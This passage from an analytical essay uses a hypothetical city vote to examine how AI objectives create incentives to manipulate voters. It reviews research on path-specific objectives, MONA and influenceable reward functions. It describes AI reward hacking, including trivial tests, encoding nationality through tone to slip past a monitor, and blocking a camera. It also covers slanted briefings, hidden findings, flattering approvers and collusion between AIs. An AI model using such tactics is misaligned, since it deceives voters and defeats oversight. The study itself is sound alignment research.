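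That rule takes its default from the AI's own behaviour. It still fails in the project example, but less badly. If the AI starts the large project with probability $q$, the default chance of continuing is $0.9 - 0.8q$. The two projects score the same when this chance is 0.52, because 0.52 × 20 − 0.48 × 5 = 8. This happens at $q = 0.475$, so the AI starts the large project 47.5% of the time. The true expected value is then about 3 points, compared with −2.5 for always starting the large project and 8 for never starting it.

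Other defaults give the right answer here, but not reliably. If the designer made the large project the default, the chance of continuing would be 0.1 and the AI would choose the modest one. This works because a path-specific score always uses the correct vote for the default action, and the modest project is worth the same whatever the vote. Causal indifference gives the two vote results equal weight, so it values the large project at 7.5 and also rejects it. If success were worth 22 points instead of 20, it would value the project at 8.5 and the AI would start it, although the project's true value would still be negative.

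Letting each action serve as its own default would give the right vote for every action. It would also restore the incentive to sway the vote because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, using the environment's actual response gives back the ordinary objective.

The ordinary objective is not clearly better for the city. An AI that counts the real vote would normally choose the modest project. But suppose that, after starting the large project, it could run a publicity campaign, with a 2-point penalty, that raised the chance of continuing from 0.1 to 0.8. Doing both would score 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 − 2 = 13, so the AI would start the large project and talk residents into accepting it. The path-specific AI would also start the large project but skip the campaign to avoid the penalty, and residents would probably cancel the project.

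The path-specific AI therefore wastes money but leaves residents free to stop the project. The other AI avoids the waste by proposing something residents will accept, but it may do so by changing what they will accept. Much of the discipline that elections impose on politicians comes from the need to propose things voters will accept, since politicians drop plans they expect voters to punish. An AI that ignores its effect on votes has no such reason to drop an unpopular plan before the vote. The city could reduce the waste by holding a vote before the AI starts anything that would be expensive to cancel.

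### Guides whose value lies in changed votes

The thorough briefing is an invented case, but researchers have already built AI systems that help people vote. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that drew on nonpartisan data from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. In an experiment during the 2024 election, 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas used either the guide or whatever source of election information they preferred. Those who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less partisan hostility, and they chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely.

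A voter guide is mainly meant to produce that closer match, which would be hard to do without changing some people's choices. Suppose a designer scored the guide by this match but held each person's choice of candidate at what it would have been with their usual source. As long as the guide didn't change their policy preferences, the score would be the same whatever the guide contained. People might also improve the match by adjusting their policy views to fit a candidate they already liked, which would be less welcome. Neither change would affect a path-specific score that held both their views and their choices at the default.

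The AI could still earn points for reducing hostility between parties, because that does not depend on who wins. It could also earn points for users' opinion of the guide, which they rated as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. An AI that could gain only in these ways would have reason to be soothing and likeable, but no reason to help users decide how to vote.

Voting advice applications, an older kind of guide, compare a user's views on policy with those of the parties, and millions of people use them. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues ran two experiments during the 2024 UK general election, one of them inside an application that the public was using. The applications gave voters lasting knowledge of how close they were to each party, shifted their party preferences towards the advice, and affected how they voted. A path-specific objective meant to stop such an application from steering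 its users would therefore give it no credit for the effect that makes it useful.

Better information can help voters without clearly moving the vote in one direction. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran an experiment with 1,463 California voters, comparing the state's official voter guide with a chatbot that drew on the guide for information about three ballot measures. Chatbot users answered in-depth questions 18% more accurately and 10% faster, and they were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. The chatbot had no clear effect on turnout or on the share of people voting yes.

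This is weaker evidence than it may seem that changed votes don't matter. Both groups had access to the same facts, so the experiment compared two ways of presenting information rather than informed voters with uninformed ones. The estimates for voting were also imprecise. And the share voting yes can stay the same while individual votes change, if as many people switch from yes to no as from no to yes. All of those switches could be improvements by the voters' own standards.

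Information can also be useful for things other than voting. Residents who know that the bridge will close can plan another way to work. If the city's score included 1.2 points for this benefit, the thorough briefing would get 7.4 and the AI would write it. But the AI would then choose facts that are useful to commuters. It would report the date of the closure but have no reason to explain how the closure changed the case for Roads.

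### Whether an indifferent AI can explain anything

In the examples so far, the AI already knows how to write a thorough briefing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a deeper difficulty in his post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, where he looks for a principled line between counseling people and manipulating them. One candidate, which is close to the idea behind path-specific objectives, is that the AI supplies relevant information without aiming to make people want any particular thing. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions about manipulation well, but he rejects it for AI systems whose main use is to discover important truths and explain them.

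Byrnes argues that to explain something new and unintuitive, a teacher has to notice where the listener is confused, think about how to clear up the confusion, and try again if the first attempt fails. This means choosing words for their effect on what the listener will believe. Beliefs and desires are entangled, so an AI that influences people's beliefs also influences what they want. An AI with no concern for what people end up believing would avoid this, but its explanations would be useless or incomprehensible. Byrnes would rather have an AI that behaves like a "disagreeable nerd" and insists on being understood.

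The bridge is an easy case by this standard. The briefing needs only one sentence to say that the bridge must close, and the city could require that sentence. Suppose instead that the AI has found that a bus lane would shorten car journeys, because enough drivers would switch to buses. Many residents would find this hard to believe, and some would read it as propaganda for Buses. The AI would need to anticipate their doubts and choose examples that answered them. Under an objective that ignores the vote, that effort would only lower the AI's score, unless the score counted residents' understanding in some other way.

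A textbook can explain difficult things without wanting anything because its author cared whether readers understood and revised it with them in mind. An AI could similarly have learned to explain well in earlier training and kept doing so out of habit. Byrnes's argument is about a hypothetical kind of AI with a motivation system loosely modelled on the human one, and Byrnes declines to comment on language models. The argument is therefore a reason to expect a language model's explanations to get worse under a score that does not reward them, but not proof that they must.

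A reader's comment on Byrnes's post defends a limited form of indifference, in which an AI aims to give people a good understanding of the questions they ask but ignores what they later do because of it. The commenter accepts that such short-sighted help would be lower in quality but thinks it would still achieve a great deal. In the city, the AI would try to make sure that a resident who asked about bus lanes understood the answer, without considering how that resident then voted.

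This separates concern for what people understand from concern for what they choose, which Byrnes's argument joins. It answers much of the objection when residents know what to ask. It helps less with the bridge closure, because residents who haven't heard of it won't ask about it.

### Leaving the public's information to others

The strongest reply to Byrnes is that the city's AI need not do the explaining. Its job is to carry out the mandate, and indifference to the vote may suit that job even if it would not suit a teacher. Farquhar and colleagues' comparison with judges supports this division of labour, since people can want a judge to ignore an election while wanting journalists and campaigners to care about it very much.

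California already divides the work of informing voters about ballot measures in this way. As Ash and colleagues describe, the Secretary of State compiles the official guide, which includes impartial analyses and the Attorney General's summaries. Supporters and opponents write the arguments for and against each measure, then rebut each other. Both care what readers believe, as Byrnes asks, and readers know which side each is on. Neither needs to be neutral, because the other can answer.

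In the city, the Roads and Buses campaigns could write the briefing between them. The AI would then have no part in persuading anyone, and a path-specific objective for its other work would lose little of value.

However, the reply depends on other people informing the public well, and California's guide shows how hard this can be. The 2024 edition was 144 pages long. In Ash and colleagues' sample, 89% of participants said they had received the guide, but only 44% found it clear. Their chatbot improved on it for in-depth questions, which suggests that voters would lose something if no AI did this work. A separate AI could do it, as long as its score did not depend on which mandate won. Carey and Everitt mention the related possibility of AI advisers that debate a plan's merits for the human who has to approve it.

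The reply also assumes that others know what the AI knows. If the AI discovered the problem with the bridge while planning the roadworks, neither campaign could mention it until the AI reported it. The path-specific objective has an advantage over the ordinary one here. With the ordinary score, reporting the discovery would lose the AI 0.8 points even if writing the report took no work, so the AI would have a reason to keep quiet. With the path-specific score, a report that took no work would not change the AI's score, so a city could require the AI to hand over its findings without working against the AI's incentives. But the AI would still have no reason to inspect the bridge for the voters' sake, and a requirement to report findings does not help if nobody has inspected the bridge.

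## Ways to keep the useful influence

Under the path-specific objective, the city's AI gains nothing by telling voters that the main bridge must close. Several repairs to the objective are meant to reward such news without rewarding slant. A repair succeeds if the AI chooses the thorough briefing over both the slanted and the neutral ones. The thorough briefing takes 1 point's worth of work, the slanted one takes half a point's worth, and the neutral one takes none.

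### Counting beliefs but not values

People vote partly on what they believe to be true and partly on what they care about. A designer could therefore split the path from the briefing to the vote, keeping the branch that runs through factual beliefs and cutting the branch that runs through values. Let $K_a$ be residents' beliefs after the actual briefing $a$, and $W_{\bar a}$ the values they would have after the neutral briefing $\bar a$. With $\varepsilon$ for chance, the vote used in the score is

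$$V(K_a,\ W_{\bar a},\ \varepsilon)$$

Whether this helps depends on how a slanted briefing works. One version might praise the freedom of driving and so appeal to values. Another might select figures that suggest the buses run half empty, and so change beliefs. If either version raises Roads' chance of winning to 0.8, the scores are:

| Briefing | Works through | Ordinary score | Score with values at their default |
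|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | neither | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Slanted, praising driving | values | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| Slanted, with selective figures | beliefs | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Thorough | beliefs | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The AI would choose the selective figures and leave out the bridge. The split removes the gain from emotional appeals, but the AI still gains as much from misleading facts. The thorough briefing also scores lower than the 6.2 it got under the full cut, in which the designer ignored every route through the vote.

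The problem is that the score favours Roads regardless of how much residents would benefit. If the AI were scored on residents' benefit, as before, the briefing with selective figures would get only 2.9, compared with 6.9 for the neutral briefing and 7.3 for the thorough one, and the AI would report the closure.

In practice, the city would probably ask residents how satisfied they were instead of measuring benefit directly, and an AI could raise their ratings by teaching them to expect little. Suppose a briefing that did this added 2 points to the ratings under either mandate and took half a point's worth of work. It would score 8.4, beating the thorough briefing, but only 6.4 if the designer held values at their default in both the vote and the ratings. The split is therefore useful when the score is roughly right but depends on what people have come to want.

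It also requires beliefs and values to be separate variables. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, defends the distinction in a comment on Byrnes's post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Telling people that a shop is closed changes their plan to go there, whereas intense stories about pigs suffering may change how much they care about pigs. News of the bridge, like news of the closed shop, changes plans. A resident still wants a short journey to work, but now votes for Buses to get it.

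Other facts change both beliefs and values. A resident who reads how many children beside the ring road have asthma learns something true and may also come to care more about clean air. The graph then needs an arrow from beliefs to values. If the designer keeps that arrow, the AI can change values by choosing which facts to present. If the designer cuts it, the model has to predict the vote of someone who knows the asthma figures but cares no more than before. Few real people are like that, which is the difficulty Armstrong and Gorman raised. Beliefs would also become a recanting witness, because the objective would count one path from beliefs to the vote and ignore another, so experiments could not identify the score.

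Some influence changes neither beliefs nor values. *Constructive Alignment* cites classic experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although both figures implied the same odds. A briefing could likewise report that nine buses in ten arrive on time or that one in ten is late. Readers of the two versions could hold the same beliefs about punctuality and the same values, yet vote differently. If a designer classed the effect of wording as an effect on beliefs, the objective would reward the AI for it. Separating beliefs from values works much better for the bridge example, where a plain fact bears on an aim people already have, than for most campaign material.

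### Grading the briefing before the vote

The city could have a panel grade the AI's briefing before anyone votes, and exclude from that grade any points the AI later earns under the mandate. The AI would then have no instrumental control incentive over the vote, and the designer would not have to separate beliefs from values.

The standard that the panel applies matters a great deal. Suppose each of the standards below is worth up to 4 points, and none of the briefings contains a false sentence. After subtracting the AI's work, the marks might be:

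| Standard | Neutral | Slanted | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: no false sentences | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Balance: as many points for one side as the other | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Readers' comprehension, with no questions about the bridge | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Readers' comprehension, with questions about the bridge | 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Scoring accuracy alone favours whichever briefing takes least work. Scoring balance lowers the slanted briefing's mark but also the thorough one's, because the closure is a true fact that counts against only one side. A comprehension test gives a sample of readers ten questions worth 0.4 points each. They get five right on average, or eight if the test covers the bridge and they have read about it in the thorough briefing. Only a test that covers the bridge leads the AI to report the closure, and the examiners can write one only if they already know there is a problem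 with the bridge. The city could give independent engineers access to the AI's findings before anyone sets the questions. The AI would then have a reason to write its briefing around the test, which is harmless only if the test covers what voters need.

A comprehension test can also avoid telling residents what to conclude. Another reader of Byrnes's post suggests that an AI should aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments it has found, but not to reach any particular conclusion. If people understood an argument and still dismissed it out of bias, the AI would not try to get around the bias. The city's examiners could ask residents to state the best case for each mandate without asking which is better.

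Good marks would not guarantee better votes. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a rational person who receives an AI's advice and then decides how much further research is worth the effort. More informative advice can lead to a worse decision, because it may make the person confident enough to skip research that the advice is not precise enough to replace. This cannot happen in the model if only two states of the world are possible, such as the bridge being sound or unsound. But a resident may also be unsure about fares, the bus depot and the length of the roadworks. The city would therefore need to check whether people who had read the briefing still went to public meetings and read the campaigns' leaflets.

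### Approval in place of outcomes

A fixed test can't anticipate everything an AI might discover. *MONA*, from a team led by the first author of the path-specific proposal, relies on an overseer's judgement instead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises only its immediate reward plus an approval term:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\big(r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big)$$

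Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $r^I$ is the immediate reward. The approval, $r^A$, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can thus learn useful long-term steps, but only ones the overseer expects to be useful.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent scores well through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. One example is slanting the briefing and then collecting points for resurfaced streets. The slant earns no points by itself, and the roadworks earn 10 points only if Roads has won.

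Under the paper's incentive theorem, a MONA agent has no control incentive over any later state or reward. The city votes after the briefing goes out, so the AI gains nothing by influencing the vote, and the designer doesn't need a default vote or a causal model of the electorate.

MONA can also reward the AI for including the news about the bridge, which the path-specific objective cannot. An overseer who understood the closure might give 4 points to the thorough briefing, 2 to the neutral one and 1 to the slanted one. After subtracting the work each briefing takes, the scores are 3, 2 and 0.5, so the AI writes the thorough briefing.

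The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

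A loan task is closer to the city's problem because it also involves slanted text. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English teacher than for a Welsh one, and almost never triggered the monitor. The MONA agent did roughly as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

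The last environment was a simple grid world in which the agent had to push one block into a hole watched by a camera. The ordinary agent used one block to obstruct the camera's view so that it could score twice, but the fully myopic MONA agent did not.

These results depend on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model decide each loan from the agent's summary and used that decision as the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone. A city would make the same mistake if it had a test audience vote after reading draft briefings, then approved the draft with the highest predicted mandate score. Using a prediction market to forecast the AI's final score would have the same problem. Competent traders would value the slanted briefing at 8.7 and the thorough one at 5.4, so an overseer who relied on them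 would reward the slant without knowing why it scored well.

MONA also limits what an AI can learn. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players until they saw that it was brilliant. An overseer could not have recognised the move's value in advance. The city's AI might get no credit for its surprising finding that a bus lane would shorten car journeys. It could explain its reasoning before the overseer decides, but the researchers warn that such explanations can make it easier to win approval for a bad action.

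### The approver becomes worth swaying

Under the theorem, the agent still has a control incentive over the approval itself, and the researchers say the agent may try to make a human rater think an action will turn out well. MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking, including flattery. A briefing is a single step, so under MONA the agent has a reason to persuade whoever approves the briefing rather than the voters.

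Suppose the approver is an official who has publicly backed Roads and gives the neutral briefing 2 points, the slanted one 3 and the thorough one 2.5. Subtracting the work leaves scores of 2, 2.5 and 1.5. The AI then slants the briefing to please the official, although it gains nothing from the vote. The voters receive the same slanted text as under the ordinary score.

Egorov and Sonin (2026) model this kind of pressure in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*. Their AI knows more than the person it advises, and its objective combines accuracy with how well off that person feels. It therefore tilts its advice towards what the person would like to believe. People who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs. People who understand the tilt can discount its predictable part, but they still learn less, because the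 AI's messages respond less to the facts.

A simpler model, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), gives a better result for people who know what to expect. Two users start with opposite views, and the AI leans towards each user's own view. If the users correctly judge how strongly it leans, they can subtract the lean, and on average it does not distort their choices. If they underestimate it, the advice does less to bring their choices together. The models differ in whether an informed reader can recover the whole message. An official who reads many briefings might learn to subtract a constant bias towards Roads, but could not recover news of a closure if the AI had left it out.

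Egorov and Sonin's results also suggest whom to appoint as approver. Their AI gives better-informed people more informative and less slanted advice, and its distortion does the most harm when a person's political preferences and prior beliefs diverge. The riskiest approver would be an official who wants Roads to win but suspects that the facts favour Buses, and an engineer with no stake in the result would be safer.

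The city could also test the AI without altering the bridge. Egorov and Sonin show that varying a person's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently can reveal how strongly the AI responds to the facts, even when the facts can't be changed. The city could describe four approvers to the AI, one for each combination of favouring Roads or Buses and thinking the bridge sound or unsound, then compare the drafts. If the closure appeared only in drafts for approvers who already thought the bridge unsound, the approval process would be failing.

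Replacing an electorate with one approver focuses the AI's incentive to persuade on a single person, who may be easier to sway than a whole city. But the city can train, observe and replace an approver, which it can't do with its voters. A panel that included both campaigns would be harder to win over with slanted news, although if its members had to agree, they might also reject true news that favored one side.

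### One AI to inform and another to execute

The city could give the briefing to an AI that plays no part in carrying out the mandate. That AI's score must not depend on who wins. The designer obviously has to exclude the points for roadworks and buses, but other links are easier to miss. If the winning side decides whether to renew the contract, or if residents rate the briefing after the result, the vote still affects the AI's prospects. Indifference to the result doesn't make the AI useful, so it also needs a reason to inform people, such as points for how well they do on a comprehension test with questions about the bridge.

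The separation also has to cover what the executing AI tells the informing AI, because under the ordinary score the executing AI would still lose 0.8 points by reporting the problem with the bridge. So even if the executing AI never speaks to a resident, it still needs a path-specific objective that scores it using the default vote.

Ward, Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement in which a helper AI advises the person who gives feedback to another AI. The helper may point out a mistake or warn of manipulation, but the supervised AI still has an incentive to deceive the person, and now the helper as well. The two AIs might also collude against the person.

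In the city example, the two AIs could have reason to make a deal. With the bridge questions on the test, the informing AI scores 2.2 for the thorough briefing and 2 for the neutral one. Leaving out the closure would lower its score by only 0.2 points and raise the executing AI's by 0.8. If the executing AI could help in return, for example by supplying street data that made later briefings easier to write, both could benefit. Scoring the executing AI by the default vote removes its gain and therefore its reason to offer the deal.

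Ward and colleagues add that some agents might cooperate without any exchange. An agent that reasons about its whole policy, not just its next action, may realise that it can shape how the other agent learns to behave, even if both are trained to care only about the current step. The city would have more reason to worry about this if it used two copies of one model. Using separately trained models from different suppliers, and keeping a public record of every message between them, would make collusion harder but would not rule it out.

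### Penalising every change of mind

A cruder repair is to penalise influence whether or not it was good. Byrnes describes a stopgap from Harms, who says nobody yet has a formal way to separate good counsel from manipulation. The stopgap compares people's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalises any difference. Harms concedes that this would discourage even conversations about the history of philosophy that helped people change in ways they would welcome.

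The earlier 5-point penalty for any result that differs from the default vote is a simple version of this. It deters slanting, but the thorough briefing also changes the result, in moods 2 and 3, because residents who learn about the bridge no longer choose Roads:

| Briefing | Ordinary score | Expected penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Slanted | 8.7 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
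| Thorough | 5.4 | 1 | 4.4 |

The AI would now need a bonus of more than 2.8 points to report the closure, compared with just over 1 point under the path-specific objective. The penalty is the same whether a true fact or a trick changes a resident's mind. Penalising shifts in residents' opinions, as well as changed results, would penalise the AI for giving true information in every mood where anyone learned from it.

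Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied that the penalty should apply only to terminal values, meaning what people want for its own sake, and not to plans. Byrnes then noted that the objection might be overstated. Byrnes still doubted that the stopgap would be useful for the brain-like AI that Byrnes studies, because the distinction between terminal values and plans seemed too complex and abstract to instil as a goal.

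Harms's version would allow the thorough briefing, since the news about the bridge changes only people's plans. But it would also allow the slanted briefing with selective figures, because misleading people about buses changes their plans but not their values. Separating beliefs from values has the same problem.

A penalty of this kind can even give the AI a reason to persuade people. Harms notes that the AI might tell the stories about pigs if they were needed to counteract some other pressure and keep a person's values near the do-nothing baseline. Ward and colleagues also warn that adding the penalty to a path-specific objective would bring back some of the bad incentives.

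### Eight answers to whose preferences count

All these repairs need some view of which changes of mind are acceptable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whether a general rule could settle this. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions move the world from one state to another and earn rewards. Their dynamic reward version is the tuple

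$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the world and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states a person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as beliefs, preferences and emotions, so the model does not need to separate beliefs from values. $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability that an action leads to each new state of the world and of the person, and $R_\theta$ is the reward function of a person in state $\theta$.

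Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy post is worth −100 to Bob. Once he believes in conspiracies, each further post is worth 100, so an AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them has a positive total from the third step onwards. Bob's original preferences favour never showing such posts, while his new ones favour always showing them. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

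They compare eight notions of alignment, each of which says whose judgement counts:

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each moment | rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | ignores earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | the person's at the start | can lock in old preferences |
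| Natural shifts reward | the person's at each moment if the AI had done nothing | gives no credit for improving on that course, and can still permit harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at each moment, with the AI barred from altering how their judgements develop | often permits little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | the person's now, looking one step ahead | can still reward influence, and makes the AI less capable |
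| Privileged reward | one that the designer considers correct | requires someone to choose it |
| ParetoUD | every one the person could reach | may permit only inaction |

ParetoUD accepts a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reachable reward function. Among those policies, it picks one that no other policy can beat under one reward function without scoring lower under another.

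Natural shifts reward most resembles a default vote, and Carroll and colleagues list Farquhar and colleagues' paper as using a similar objective. It scores the AI by

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The resemblance is not exact. The formula weights judgements by their overall probability without the AI, whereas the city's default vote is calculated separately for each mood. Initial reward resembles a default frozen at last year's result. Constrained real-time reward also relies on the course that opinion would take without the AI, but as a limit on what the AI may do, like Harms's penalty turned into a ban.

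Carroll and colleagues find that each notion either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious, and the city example supports this. Real-time reward is close to the ordinary score and favours the slanted briefing. Natural shifts reward has the same problem as the large project that voters would cancel, which scored very well by the default vote but seemed terrible to residents once the digging had started. The paper's example is Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Derek would keep longing for it without the AI, so an AI that serves that longing pushes Derek into poetry. Constrained real-time reward forbids the thorough briefing, because the news about the bridge changes what residents want.

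Myopic reward would also miss some slant. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns the most reward at the first step but loses the user's trust later. A shorter horizon removes the gain from converting Bob but ignores clickbait's later damage, so no horizon is safe in general. A short horizon would likewise miss the later damage from a sensational briefing that scores well with its first readers.

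ParetoUD seems the most promising for a vote, since it permits influence that everyone would welcome. But suppose Roads supporters judge a briefing only by Roads' chance of winning, Buses supporters only by Buses' chance, and doing nothing means sending the neutral briefing:

| Briefing | Value to Roads supporters | Value to Buses supporters | Value to residents who want good transport |
|---|---|---|---|
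| Neutral | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Slanted | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.3 |

The thorough briefing makes Roads supporters worse off and the slanted one makes Buses supporters worse off, so ParetoUD permits only the neutral briefing. With two opposed camps, any change in the odds harms one of them, even if the information behind it is true. The last column uses the earlier figures for residents' benefit with the bridge closed, before subtracting the AI's work. If every resident judged the briefing by those figures, ParetoUD would choose the thorough one. Whether it rules out the thorough briefing therefore depends on whether $\theta$ describes the side that people are on or what they hope to get from it. Harms makes the same distinction.

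Carroll and colleagues' examples prove that each of the eight notions can fail, but not that each fails in most real cases, and a ninth might do better. The examples also assume that the designer already knows people's reward functions and how these change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. A more serious limitation is that their model cannot directly represent people's preferences about how their minds are changed. For example, residents may accept being outvoted after an open debate but object to the same result after a misleading leaflet.

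Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to groups by letting $\theta$ stand for a group's combined preferences. Most of the finding should carry over, because a group's views also change and an AI can also benefit from changing them. But $\theta$ may flip when hardly anyone has changed their mind, since a 2.7-point shift in support can turn a Buses majority into a Roads majority. Majority preferences may not even form a reward function. If three equal groups rank the options Roads–Buses–Trams, Buses–Trams–Roads and Trams–Roads–Buses, two thirds of residents prefer Roads to Buses, two thirds prefer Buses to Trams, and two thirds prefer Trams to Roads. No reward function can score each option above the next in that circle.

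A group has an advantage over Bob because it can agree beforehand on when to vote, who may campaign and how long the result will bind, and so decide which of its changing views will count. With such rules, the group can judge influence by how people exert it as well as by where it leads. The city could apply these rules to an AI's briefing without choosing among the eight notions.
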